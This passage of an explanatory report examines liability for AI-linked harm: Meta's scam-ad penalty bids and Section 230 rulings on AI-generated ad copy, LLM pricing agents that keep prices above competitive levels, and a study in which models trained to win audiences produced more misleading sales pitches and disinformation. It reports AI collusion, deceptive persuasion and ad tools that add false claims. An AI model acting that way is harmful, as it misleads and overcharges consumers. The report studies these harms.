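In the first row, the scammer must bid at least $5/0.6 = $8.33 for the bid to be worth $5 after the reduction. The victim sees the same ad as before, and the platform keeps the extra $3.33. In the second row, the penalty deters the scammer because the honest ad takes the scam's place. The scammer would have to pay $7/0.6 = $11.67 to win that auction back, which would be a loss if showing the ad is worth $10 to the scammer.

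A scammer who expects to make $20 from each showing can bid $20, which the penalty reduces to $12, still enough to beat the $5 and $7 bids. The penalty is therefore less effective against scams that make more money per showing.

Whether the penalty raises the platform's revenue depends on the rival bids. If the honest bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, the penalty raises average revenue from $5.00 to $5.40 per auction. If the range is $0 to $20, average revenue falls from $7.50 to $5.70. The scammer wins 40% fewer auctions in both cases. It is therefore quite possible that revenue fell slightly, as Stone stated, and that higher prices offset part of what Meta lost, as Reuters described.

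But Stone was comparing the penalty with doing nothing. In this kind of auction, the penalty never earns the platform less than a ban would, provided the other bids stay the same, because a penalised scammer who wins has to pay and one who loses can still push up the price for the honest winner. The penalty can therefore reduce fraud compared with doing nothing and still earn the platform more than a ban.

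### Section 230 and material contribution

In the United States, a platform may escape liability even for a loss it clearly helped to cause. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from many claims over what other people post. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) quotes the central clause, which bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that another content provider supplied.

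Under Section 230, a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one ad can have two providers. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers California) held that a service loses Section 230's protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The law professor Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, gives the example of a service that changes "Joe is not a thief" to "Joe is a thief".

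The Ninth Circuit applied the test to scam ads in Calise v. Meta in June 2024. Facebook users claimed that Meta had sought out and assisted Chinese advertisers even though about 30% of them posted fraudulent ads. The court regarded this assistance as neutral because honest advertisers received it too. It held that Section 230 barred the claims for negligence and unjust enrichment, which would have required Meta to vet other people's ads. Section 230 did not bar the claim that Meta had broken promises in its own terms of service, because a promise creates a separate duty.

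Later that month another judge let an impersonation case go ahead. Scammers had used the identity of a businessman named Forrest to sell fake cryptocurrency investments, and he argued that Meta's tools helped determine what the ads looked like. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* traces the argument in Bouck to this ruling.

### Two rulings on the same day

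On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California decided two cases about penny-stock scams advertised on Facebook and Instagram. He denied Meta immunity in Bouck but upheld it in Suddeth v. Meta Platforms.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the Bouck ruling. The investors alleged that the CLEU scammers used three Meta tools. Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta expects to work best. Dynamic Creative recombines pictures and text that the advertiser supplies. Advantage+ Creative generates new text and images with AI. The complaint described at least 86 variations of ads featuring Subramanian. Seeborg held that, if the allegations were true, Meta had created some of the false statements itself.

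He relied partly on a test by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had drafted an ad asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. Advantage+ gave Horwitz ten alternatives. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and offered steady weekly income from "our proven system". Horwitz had not claimed to have a system, so the software had added a false claim. The test shows that the tool could add false claims, but not that it did so for the CLEU scammers. Their central lie was Subramanian's endorsement, which they may well have supplied themselves.

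The Suddeth plaintiffs were financial advisers whose names and faces scammers had used to promote another stock, Pheton Holdings. They argued that Meta had helped develop the ads by amplifying them, using its software to find the people most likely to respond. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to misuse the advisers' identities, and that Meta's targeting tools worked the same way whatever an ad contained. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

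The rulings don't establish that Meta contributed more to the CLEU ads than to the Pheton ads. Seeborg ruled only on the allegations, which differed. The Bouck complaint described AI-generated text and images, while the Suddeth complaint blamed the scammers alone for making the ads. It also noted that the full extent of Meta's role was in Meta's "exclusive possession". Both groups of scammers may have used the same tools, and only Meta's records would show whether they did.

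### Knowledge held by automated review

Even without immunity, Meta would be liable for aiding and abetting fraud under California law only if the investors showed that it gave substantial help and knew about the particular fraud. Seeborg agreed with Meta that knowing about scams in general was not enough. But he wrote that the ads were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta recognised the fraud when the ads passed its review. Meta answered that its review was largely automated, a reply Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta itself had chosen to use software. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and fantastic returns.

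Goldman's later post, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that Seeborg skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg also did not develop the alternative argument that a company that leaves review to software is deliberately avoiding knowledge.

Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the court's reasoning penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review. Tushnet also expects difficulty for the investors, because if the fraud was obvious at a glance, Meta can question whether it was reasonable for them to rely on the ad.

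Tushnet is right that passing a filter is weak evidence of knowledge, because a filter also passes the scams it fails to detect. A fraud score is better evidence. Before applying a penalty bid, Meta's software must estimate how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. Meta then sets a price based on that estimate, so it can't easily claim that it was unaware of the risk. Still, rating an advertiser 90% likely to be a fraudster falls short of knowing that a given ad is false, and courts would have to decide whether it is enough.

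Sometimes people at Meta knew too. In 2024 the company found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its top 200 advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the advertiser more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties, but did not say when. A victim of an ad that Beijing Tengze ran after the finding would have a much stronger case on knowledge than the Bouck investors, because Meta could not argue that only its software had detected the problem.

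If scores count against a company, it has an incentive to stop calculating them. A legal standard based on what Meta should have known would avoid this, because a platform would gain nothing by choosing not to look.

Knowledge may matter less if courts treat AI-written copy as Meta's own speech. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who analysed Bouck for the law firm Katten, point out that someone who helps with false advertising is liable only if they know about it, while someone who creates a false ad can be directly liable without intending to deceive. They call the difference "monumental" and doubt that other courts will necessarily follow Seeborg.

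### Why Bouck failed in June

Meta again asked Seeborg to dismiss Bouck, this time under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. The act bars large class actions brought under state law over false statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of certain securities. Congress passed it because lawyers were using state law to avoid strict federal rules for securities fraud cases.

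The only disputed element was the connection between the ads and the purchases. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, a false statement has that connection if it makes a significant difference to someone's decision to buy or sell. The investors argued that the ads never mentioned CLEU and had only led them to the WhatsApp groups. Seeborg replied that, by their own account, they wouldn't have joined the groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements. He dismissed the case on June 11, 2026.

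The investors could hardly have avoided this, because the securities law barred the suit if the ads affected their purchases, and Meta hadn't caused the loss if they didn't. Arguing that Meta helped create the ads got the investors past Section 230, but it also made the case about Meta's own false statements, which the securities law covers.

The dismissal doesn't mean that Meta contributed nothing. It was without prejudice, so the investors may sue again under a different theory, such as federal securities fraud. Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and even harder to win against Facebook.

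### Creating and amplifying

The March rulings give a lot of weight to whether Meta helped write an ad or only helped people see it. This distinction is a poor guide to how much Meta contributed to the harm. In a hypothetical example, a scammer spends the same budget in four ways.

| | Shown to people at random | Shown to people likely to click |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scammer's own wording | 10 victims | 60 victims |
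| AI wording | 15 victims | 90 victims |

With both features in use, there are 90 victims. Removing the AI wording would prevent 30 of the losses, and removing the targeted delivery would prevent 75. But the platform would lose its legal protection only because of the AI wording. The real effects could be reversed, and the legal result would be the same, because the test doesn't measure either effect.

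Horwitz's experiment offers a little evidence that delivery matters more than AI-written copy. He turned down all the AI versions and ran his own wording. Meta still showed the ads to more than 20,000 people, and he received over three dozen inquiries. The ads attracted interest without AI copy, though nobody would have seen them if Meta hadn't delivered them. Because he ran no AI versions, the test can't show how many more people they would have drawn in.

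Personalisation probably adds to this effect. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treats the click as a sign of interest. This can do harm even if no ad becomes more persuasive, because people who have just shown that they might fall for a scam get more chances to do so.

A defender of the legal test can reply that it was never meant to measure causal contribution. On Wright and Puppe's view, the wrongful aspect of the conduct is what matters in law, and in a scam ad that is the false claim. Delivery software passes that claim on unchanged, but a text generator can add a new false claim.

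Baran and colleagues answer that a generative tool is just as neutral, since it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. This seems wrong for a case like Horwitz's, where the advertiser asked a question and the tool supplied a false promise. Their argument is more persuasive when the tool only changes a background or rewords a lie the scammer typed in. A court could separate these cases by comparing the scammer's input with the finished ad and identifying the false statements that appear only in the ad.

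The distinction is also hard to apply because Meta's product both writes ads and decides which ones to deliver. Through Advantage+, Meta invited Horwitz to approve all ten versions at once, after which it would test them and spend his money on whichever performed best. If a scammer accepts that offer, most people who see the ad will see a version that the software wrote and then selected because people responded to it, and both steps are needed to find the most effective false claim.

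### Appeals and newer suits

On July 17, 2026, another judge in Northern California followed Seeborg and dismissed two more penny-stock suits, Daigneau v. Meta and Irving v. Meta, under the rule on securities class actions. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* put the investors' combined losses at nearly $30 million. The investors appear to have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026), so the Ninth Circuit may decide whether Seeborg read the statute correctly.

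When the Suddeth plaintiffs amended their complaint, they dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only inside WhatsApp groups, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit*. Meta's ad tools therefore have little or no part in the wrong they now allege. At a hearing on August 6, the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

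Calise is now about Meta's promises. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White let the contract claims proceed, and Meta appealed. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), filed with five consumer and advertising-watchdog groups, quotes a statement in Facebook's 2021 terms that "we will take appropriate action" on learning of harmful conduct. White found this to be an "unambiguous and well-defined" promise, while Seeborg found the terms before him in Suddeth only aspirational. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued in September 2026 that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content. But the users' claim is narrower, because the promise covers only harm that Meta has learned about. If White's reading is upheld on appeal, a fraud score could also become evidence in a contract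 case.

More recent plaintiffs have brought claims that may avoid the obstacles in Bouck. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 and the Consumer Federation of America did so in April 2026, neither as an investor in a stock. *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes Dassanayake v. Meta, in which victims of cryptocurrency scams allege that Meta's tools helped create and target the ads. The securities law may not apply to their claims, because it covers only certain securities, mainly those traded on national exchanges. In November, a maker of grooming tools for horses and pets sued over ads for counterfeits that used its pictures, according to Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*. Section 230 doesn't limit federal copyright or trademark claims, so that company may not need to show that Meta created anything.

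A ruling on August 10, 2026 in a different set of cases could help all of these plaintiffs. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Nguyen (2026) held for the Ninth Circuit that Meta cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. The judge wrote that Section 230 is "a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex, 2026) and does not make a company immune from being sued. If Meta's first motions fail, a case can therefore usually proceed to the exchange of evidence. Plaintiffs could then ask for what the scammer typed into Advantage+, what the software produced, the advertiser's fraud score on that day and any penalty that Meta applied.

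## Tracing harm that arises from competition between AI systems

A scam ad has a scammer behind it, but when competing firms let software set their prices, customers can end up paying too much even though nobody lied to them and no firm made an agreement with a rival. Competition can also harm customers by rewarding systems that mislead them. Either problem may stay hidden when a company tests only its own system, so investigators have to watch several systems compete.

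### How prices can rise without an agreement

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs raise prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to. The competitive level is the price at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone.

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a market in which A's sales in each period, here a day, are

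100 × a / (a + b + 1), where a = e^(4 × (2 − A's price)) and b = e^(4 × (2 − B's price)).

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither seller. The formula gives these daily profits, with prices rounded to the cent:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both keep prices high | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $40.99 | $20.20 |
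| Price war | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |

1. Both sellers charge $1.92, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose.
2. A cuts its price to $1.66 and earns an extra $7.24 that day, mostly from B's customers.
3. B sees the cut and responds. Prices fall to the competitive level of $1.47, and A earns $11.46 a day less than it did before the cut.
4. One seller raises its price again, the other follows, and both return to $1.92.

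A loses more from one day of price war than it gained by cutting its price. The cut would still be profitable if A valued a dollar tomorrow at less than about 63 cents today (7.24/11.46), but a more patient seller will leave its price alone. It can decide this without any message from B, as long as it can see B's price and has a reason to expect B to respond. Meanwhile, customers pay 31% more than the competitive price.

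A high price alone doesn't prove that pricing programs are colluding, because a program that has never tried a lower price may charge just as much. An investigator can distinguish the two cases by making one seller cut its price and watching how the other responds.

### From trial and error to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early experiment. The sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand.

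Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, which need long and expensive training and are easy for a competitor to exploit. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the programs' collusion also tends to break down when a new rival arrives, because each program has adapted to the one it trained against.

Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues gave each of two sellers an agent built on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices but only its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also software.

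The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, and the profitability wording brought the sellers close to monopoly profits. The average price was $1.69 with the wording about lower prices. Agents with the profitability wording also answered correctly, 20 times out of 20, when asked whether a lower price sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

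Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should make them less patient, but it barely changed the average price. The problem also persisted with a newer model. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording, the average price was $1.79.

When bidders in an auction keep prices low, they gain at the seller's expense. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value and leave almost no profit. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the researchers stressed in the instructions that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when they stressed that higher bids win more often. An operator of an advertising auction could lose revenue this way even if no advertiser planned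 it.

### Is the threat of a price war enough?

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents. When they used sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 3.8 cents. So the written plans influence prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may account for some of the change.

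In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the profitability wording, a seller followed a $1 change in its rival's price with a change of about 10 cents in the next period, and some of that carried over to later periods. If B responded to A's 26-cent cut at that rate, B's price would eventually fall by only about 5 cents. A could keep charging $1.66 and earn about $39 a day, more than the $33.75 it earned at the high price. This estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a steep cut might provoke a stronger response. Still, it suggests the agents were more cautious than their rivals' behaviour warranted.

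A further experiment supports this. When the researchers had an agent with the profitability wording compete against one with the wording about lower prices, both charged more than the competitive price, but the second agent charged less than the first and earned more. A firm could therefore profit by abandoning the high-price pattern, so the pattern looks more like a shared tendency of the agents than a well-enforced cartel.

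### Evidence from less tidy markets

Most of these experiments involve two similar sellers, and real markets are more varied. *Sticky Collusion* summarises earlier work in which collusion between language models persisted when the models differed in size but broke down when Q-learning programs were introduced. Adding sellers generally reduced collusion, though not with every addition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that unequal access to market data makes collusion harder to sustain, because a seller that can't reliably detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) acknowledges critics who see no evidence of systematic collusion outside such simulations.

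Some evidence does come from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the pattern of an interaction harm, because neither station's choice was enough by itself to raise margins. The paper also cites research in which one firm's faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers, so a second adopter isn't always necessary.

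### When competition rewards deception

Price collusion harms customers because sellers compete too little. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models compete hard for an audience's approval. The researchers gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each text, the model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

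These results are from that version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Setting and harm measured | Model | Win rate | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
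| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models became less truthful in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, so the trade-off between accuracy and winning isn't inevitable.

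The paper's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The first is a gain in win rate, and no actual sales took place. The second is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

Those three pitches can't explain much of Llama's success. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which its win rate rose. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that were more persuasive without being false. In sales, deception looks more like a side effect of the training than the way the model won customers. A firm could probably filter out the false pitches and keep nearly all the benefit.

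It is also unclear how much of the change competition caused. The two messages in each contest came from the same model, so no rival company was involved, and a monopolist could train its model the same way to improve its advertising. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful with almost no gain in win rate, which suggests that the training itself may have caused some of the decline in truthfulness. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the decline came from the training itself.

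The simulated audience is a further limit because GPT-4o mini played all 20 people, who may share tastes that real customers don't have. They also made a single choice and moved on, whereas a real buyer can discover that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, which gives the seller a reason to be honest. When El and Zou asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the finding that the pitches became more persuasive, but not that people reward deception.

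### Testing a system alone and among rivals

An investigator can test whether competition caused a harm by running the same system alone, against copies of itself, against different rivals and under changed market rules.

| Test | What the result can show | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Harm that appears without rivals comes from the system or its instructions | The vendor, or the firm that wrote the instructions |
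| Against copies | Harm that appears only here comes from competitors using the same product | The vendor, which knows how many of them do |
| Against different rivals | Harm that remains has a cause wider than one product | Each firm for its own instructions, and the market's designer |
| Under changed rules | Harm that shrinks depends partly on the old rules | The market's designer |

When GPT-4 was the only seller in the pricing experiments, it earned at least 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of the later periods. A seller without rivals is supposed to charge a monopoly price, so this run can't show whether the model colludes, but it does rule out the simpler explanation that the model can't price a product. A deceptive sales assistant is different, because a false claim is harmful whether or not there are other sellers.

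When harm arises from competition between copies of the same AI system, the vendor bears most of the responsibility for preventing it. A shop owner can't see which software competitors use, and asking the software may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. The vendor could run two copies against each other before selling the product to competing firms. If changing one firm's instructions lowers prices, that firm has also contributed to the harm, though it could hardly have known this before somebody ran the test.

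The investigator needs a competitive baseline, which researchers can calculate in a laboratory but can't observe directly in a real market. One substitute is to see how prices change when a rival joins that follows a no-regret strategy, meaning that over time it earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have earned. *Sticky Collusion* cites work in which one such seller was enough to break up algorithmic collusion. If prices fall sharply when the rival joins, they were probably too high before.

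Replacing a product midway has the same weakness as starting a replay midway, because the earlier history can still affect the result. *Sticky Collusion* reports that collusion between language models can persist after researchers remove the incentive for it or replace one of the participants. An investigator who sees no change after a swap might therefore wrongly clear the replaced product's vendor, unless the test also restarts with an empty history. *Sticky Collusion* restarts every version of its experiment from the same saved history, so its results show what sustains collusion but not what started it.

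Changing a market's rules can show what its designer contributes. Suppose B could see A's price only after ten days. A would gain about $72 by undercutting before B responded, and a price war would have to last seven days to cancel that gain. B might notice its falling sales sooner, but it couldn't be sure that A was the reason. But customers also need to see prices, so a designer can't just hide them.

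Rules in an agent's instructions may not be enough. *Sticky Collusion* describes an experiment in which telling agents not to collude did not reliably stop them, while an enforced rule worked. The designer may also have the wrong incentives. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Together, these strategies cost customers money, and the company best placed to change the rules was among those that gained.

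### Competition law's need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two firms whose agents separately settle on $1.92 have not clearly made such an agreement. Deceptive advertising is easier to challenge legally, because US consumer law prohibits it even when a firm acts alone. A seller whose model invents a silicone case can't avoid that prohibition by citing pressure from rivals.

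Plaintiffs in pricing cases have therefore focused on software that competitors share. In a "hub-and-spoke" case, the vendor is the hub and each customer's contract with it is a spoke. The plaintiffs must show that the customers also had an understanding with each other.

RealPage's software recommended rents to competing landlords. Renters sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that landlords pooled private data through the software and used it to raise rents together. Such an arrangement could raise prices without any price wars, because a program that advises both sellers in the example and is designed to maximize their joint profit would recommend $1.92 to each from the start. An investigator could separate the effect of the pooled data from that of the shared software by recalculating the recommendations for the same apartments using only public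 data.

No court has decided whether RealPage's software raised rents unlawfully. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements with the renters, according to an October 15 filing. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, puts the fund at $359,925,000 for leases between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants would pay that sum to end the case, so it can't serve as an estimate of the overcharge. Government cases have also led to settlements, including one between the landlord Willow Bridge and the Justice Department (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

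In the hotel cases, much depended on what the plaintiffs alleged. Several Las Vegas hotels had licensed software from Cendyn that recommended room prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit held that competing hotels' independent purchases of these licences did not by themselves give guests a claim under Section 1. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reported that in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

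Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels over the same vendor's software. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement among the hotels, and it was the first appeals court to directly address a hub-and-spoke claim about pricing algorithms. The two decisions are therefore compatible. Neither court measured the software's effect on room prices. That effect would depend partly on how often hotels accepted its recommendations.

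### What California changed

California amended its competition law in October 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect in 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing someone else into adopting its recommended price. The law applies to every industry, not only housing.

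AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start. According to Ziser Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*, it lowers the pleading standard without changing which conduct is prohibited. Paul, Weiss explain that plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but don't need facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps plaintiffs when the evidence is inside a vendor's software and they can't get it until a court lets the case proceed. They still have to prove the conspiracy later.

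Earlier versions of the bill were much broader. An early draft from the California Legislature would have banned pricing algorithms that used competitors' nonpublic data, without requiring proof of an agreement. A later version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have prohibited vendors from distributing a common algorithm to two or more people with the intent that they use it to price similar products. Two sellers whose separate agents learned to avoid price wars would probably not be liable under the final law, because they neither conspired nor coerced anyone.

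California has since gone further on monopolies. In September, LAist reported that the governor had signed another bill (*Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle*, 2026). *California to get more power to sue big businesses under anti-monopoly bill* (Wolffe, 2026) described it as giving prosecutors new powers over anti-competitive practices. The law could matter for a dominant software vendor, but it doesn't obviously help against several small sellers with independent agents.

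### Should there be liability without agreement?

The argument for liability starts with the customer, who pays $1.92 whether the sellers met to set prices or their software tracked one another's prices. Requiring an agreement made sense when people usually had to talk to coordinate. If software can coordinate without communication, enforcers who must show an agreement will catch only the cartels careless enough to leave messages. Firms also keep the extra profit, so they have little reason to investigate why their margins rose. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, as telling a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

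The main difficulty is specifying what firms must do instead. In the example, B punished A by lowering its price, which is also what a competitive seller would do. A ban on responding to rivals would prohibit competition. A ban on charging too much would require courts to estimate the competitive price, and honest firms could lose a case because a shortage or a popular product had raised their margins. Most of the experimental evidence also comes from simulated markets with two sellers, which is weak grounds for penalising a firm in a market with twenty.

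A duty to test would avoid some of these problems. A vendor that sells pricing agents to competitors could run copies against each other and against a no-regret seller, then fix the product or warn its customers if prices stayed high. It would be liable for skipping the test or ignoring the result, and a court wouldn't have to decide the right price for every product. The duty should cover what a vendor ought to have found, as with Meta's fraud scores.

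This would work best for products like RealPage's, where one company serves many competitors. It would do less about high prices that arise when different vendors' agents interact, because no vendor can test its product against every rival's current version. A marketplace operator could run that test if sellers gave it access to their agents. In an open market such as petrol retailing, a competition authority would probably have to run it.

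## Turning several causes into shares

When an investigation finds several causes, somebody usually wants to know how much each one contributed. For the sales assistant, we can't treat the number of cases that removing a factor would prevent as that factor's share, because some cases would be counted under more than one factor. Researchers have proposed several ways to give each party a number, but some of these numbers aren't shares of a total.

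### How close a party was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single supporter could have, although together they caused the victory. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the party's own conduct became decisive. Each supporter has a degree of 1 in the close election. In the 11–0 election the degree is 1/6, because five other people would have to switch first. A party that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

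If the exchange fills both orders at once, the two trading agents that each sold enough to crash a price each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because either order becomes decisive if the other is removed. If A's order arrives first and the exchange rejects B's, B's degree is 0. A's degree is 1 if the analyst may consider a case where B's order goes unfilled even without A's order, and 1/2 if the analyst rules out that case as unrealistic. Chockler and Halpern discuss both treatments, so two careful analysts could report different numbers for the same events.

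These degrees aren't shares, because they can add up to more than 1. In a sales conversation that needed all three factors, the developer, the deployer and the rivals each have a degree of 1. The measure describes dilution well. With five interchangeable rivals, each rival's degree falls to 1/5. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted participants' judgments about groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

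In long sequences of decisions, a party's own earlier mistakes can count towards k and so lower its degree of responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) therefore proposes versions of the measure in which an agent can't reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have had to change. The paper also finds that standard definitions of causation often ignore how one agent's move depends on earlier moves. In simulated card games, correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure.

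### Adding beliefs and costs

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

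Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. They compare what a party did with an alternative:

blameworthiness = (probability of harm with the action − probability with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

A negative difference in probability counts as zero, as does a negative extra cost. If there are several alternatives, only the highest result counts. N has to be larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse.

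Suppose the sales assistant's developer could have avoided training to please for an extra $2 million, and N is $10 million. If the developer expected shops to use the model without a sales instruction and without rivals, the training raised the expected rate of misleading cases from 4 to 10 per 1,000. Blameworthiness is then 0.006 × 0.8 = 0.0048. If the developer expected both the instruction and the rivals, the expected rate rose from 28 to 100 per 1,000, and blameworthiness is 0.072 × 0.8 = 0.0576, twelve times as much. With N at $4 million, both results would be more than a third lower. The choice of N is a judgment about how much a company should spend to avoid harm, so no experiment can settle it.

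The beliefs can be those the party should have held, rather than those it did hold. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who didn't read a drug's warnings, and suggest using what the doctor would have believed after reading them. Similarly, a developer that never tested its model with a sales instruction shouldn't benefit from its belief that shops wouldn't use one.

Blame needs to be assessed differently for groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten of them overfish. Each fisherman overfishes, correctly expecting at least ten others to do the same, so his own blameworthiness is almost zero even though the group plainly destroyed the stock. AI developers who all adopt a bad practice because everyone else has adopted it could make the same excuse.

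Friedenberg and Halpern respond by first measuring the group's blameworthiness, taking into account how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate. The fishermen's group blameworthiness would be low if they had no common language and high if they could easily have agreed on fines. The result for an individual still depends on debatable inputs. In another example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone agrees should pass. A member's blameworthiness is 0.073 if the burden of changing her vote is set at 2,000 units and 0.120 if it is set at 500, while the group's stays at 0.390.

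### The Shapley value

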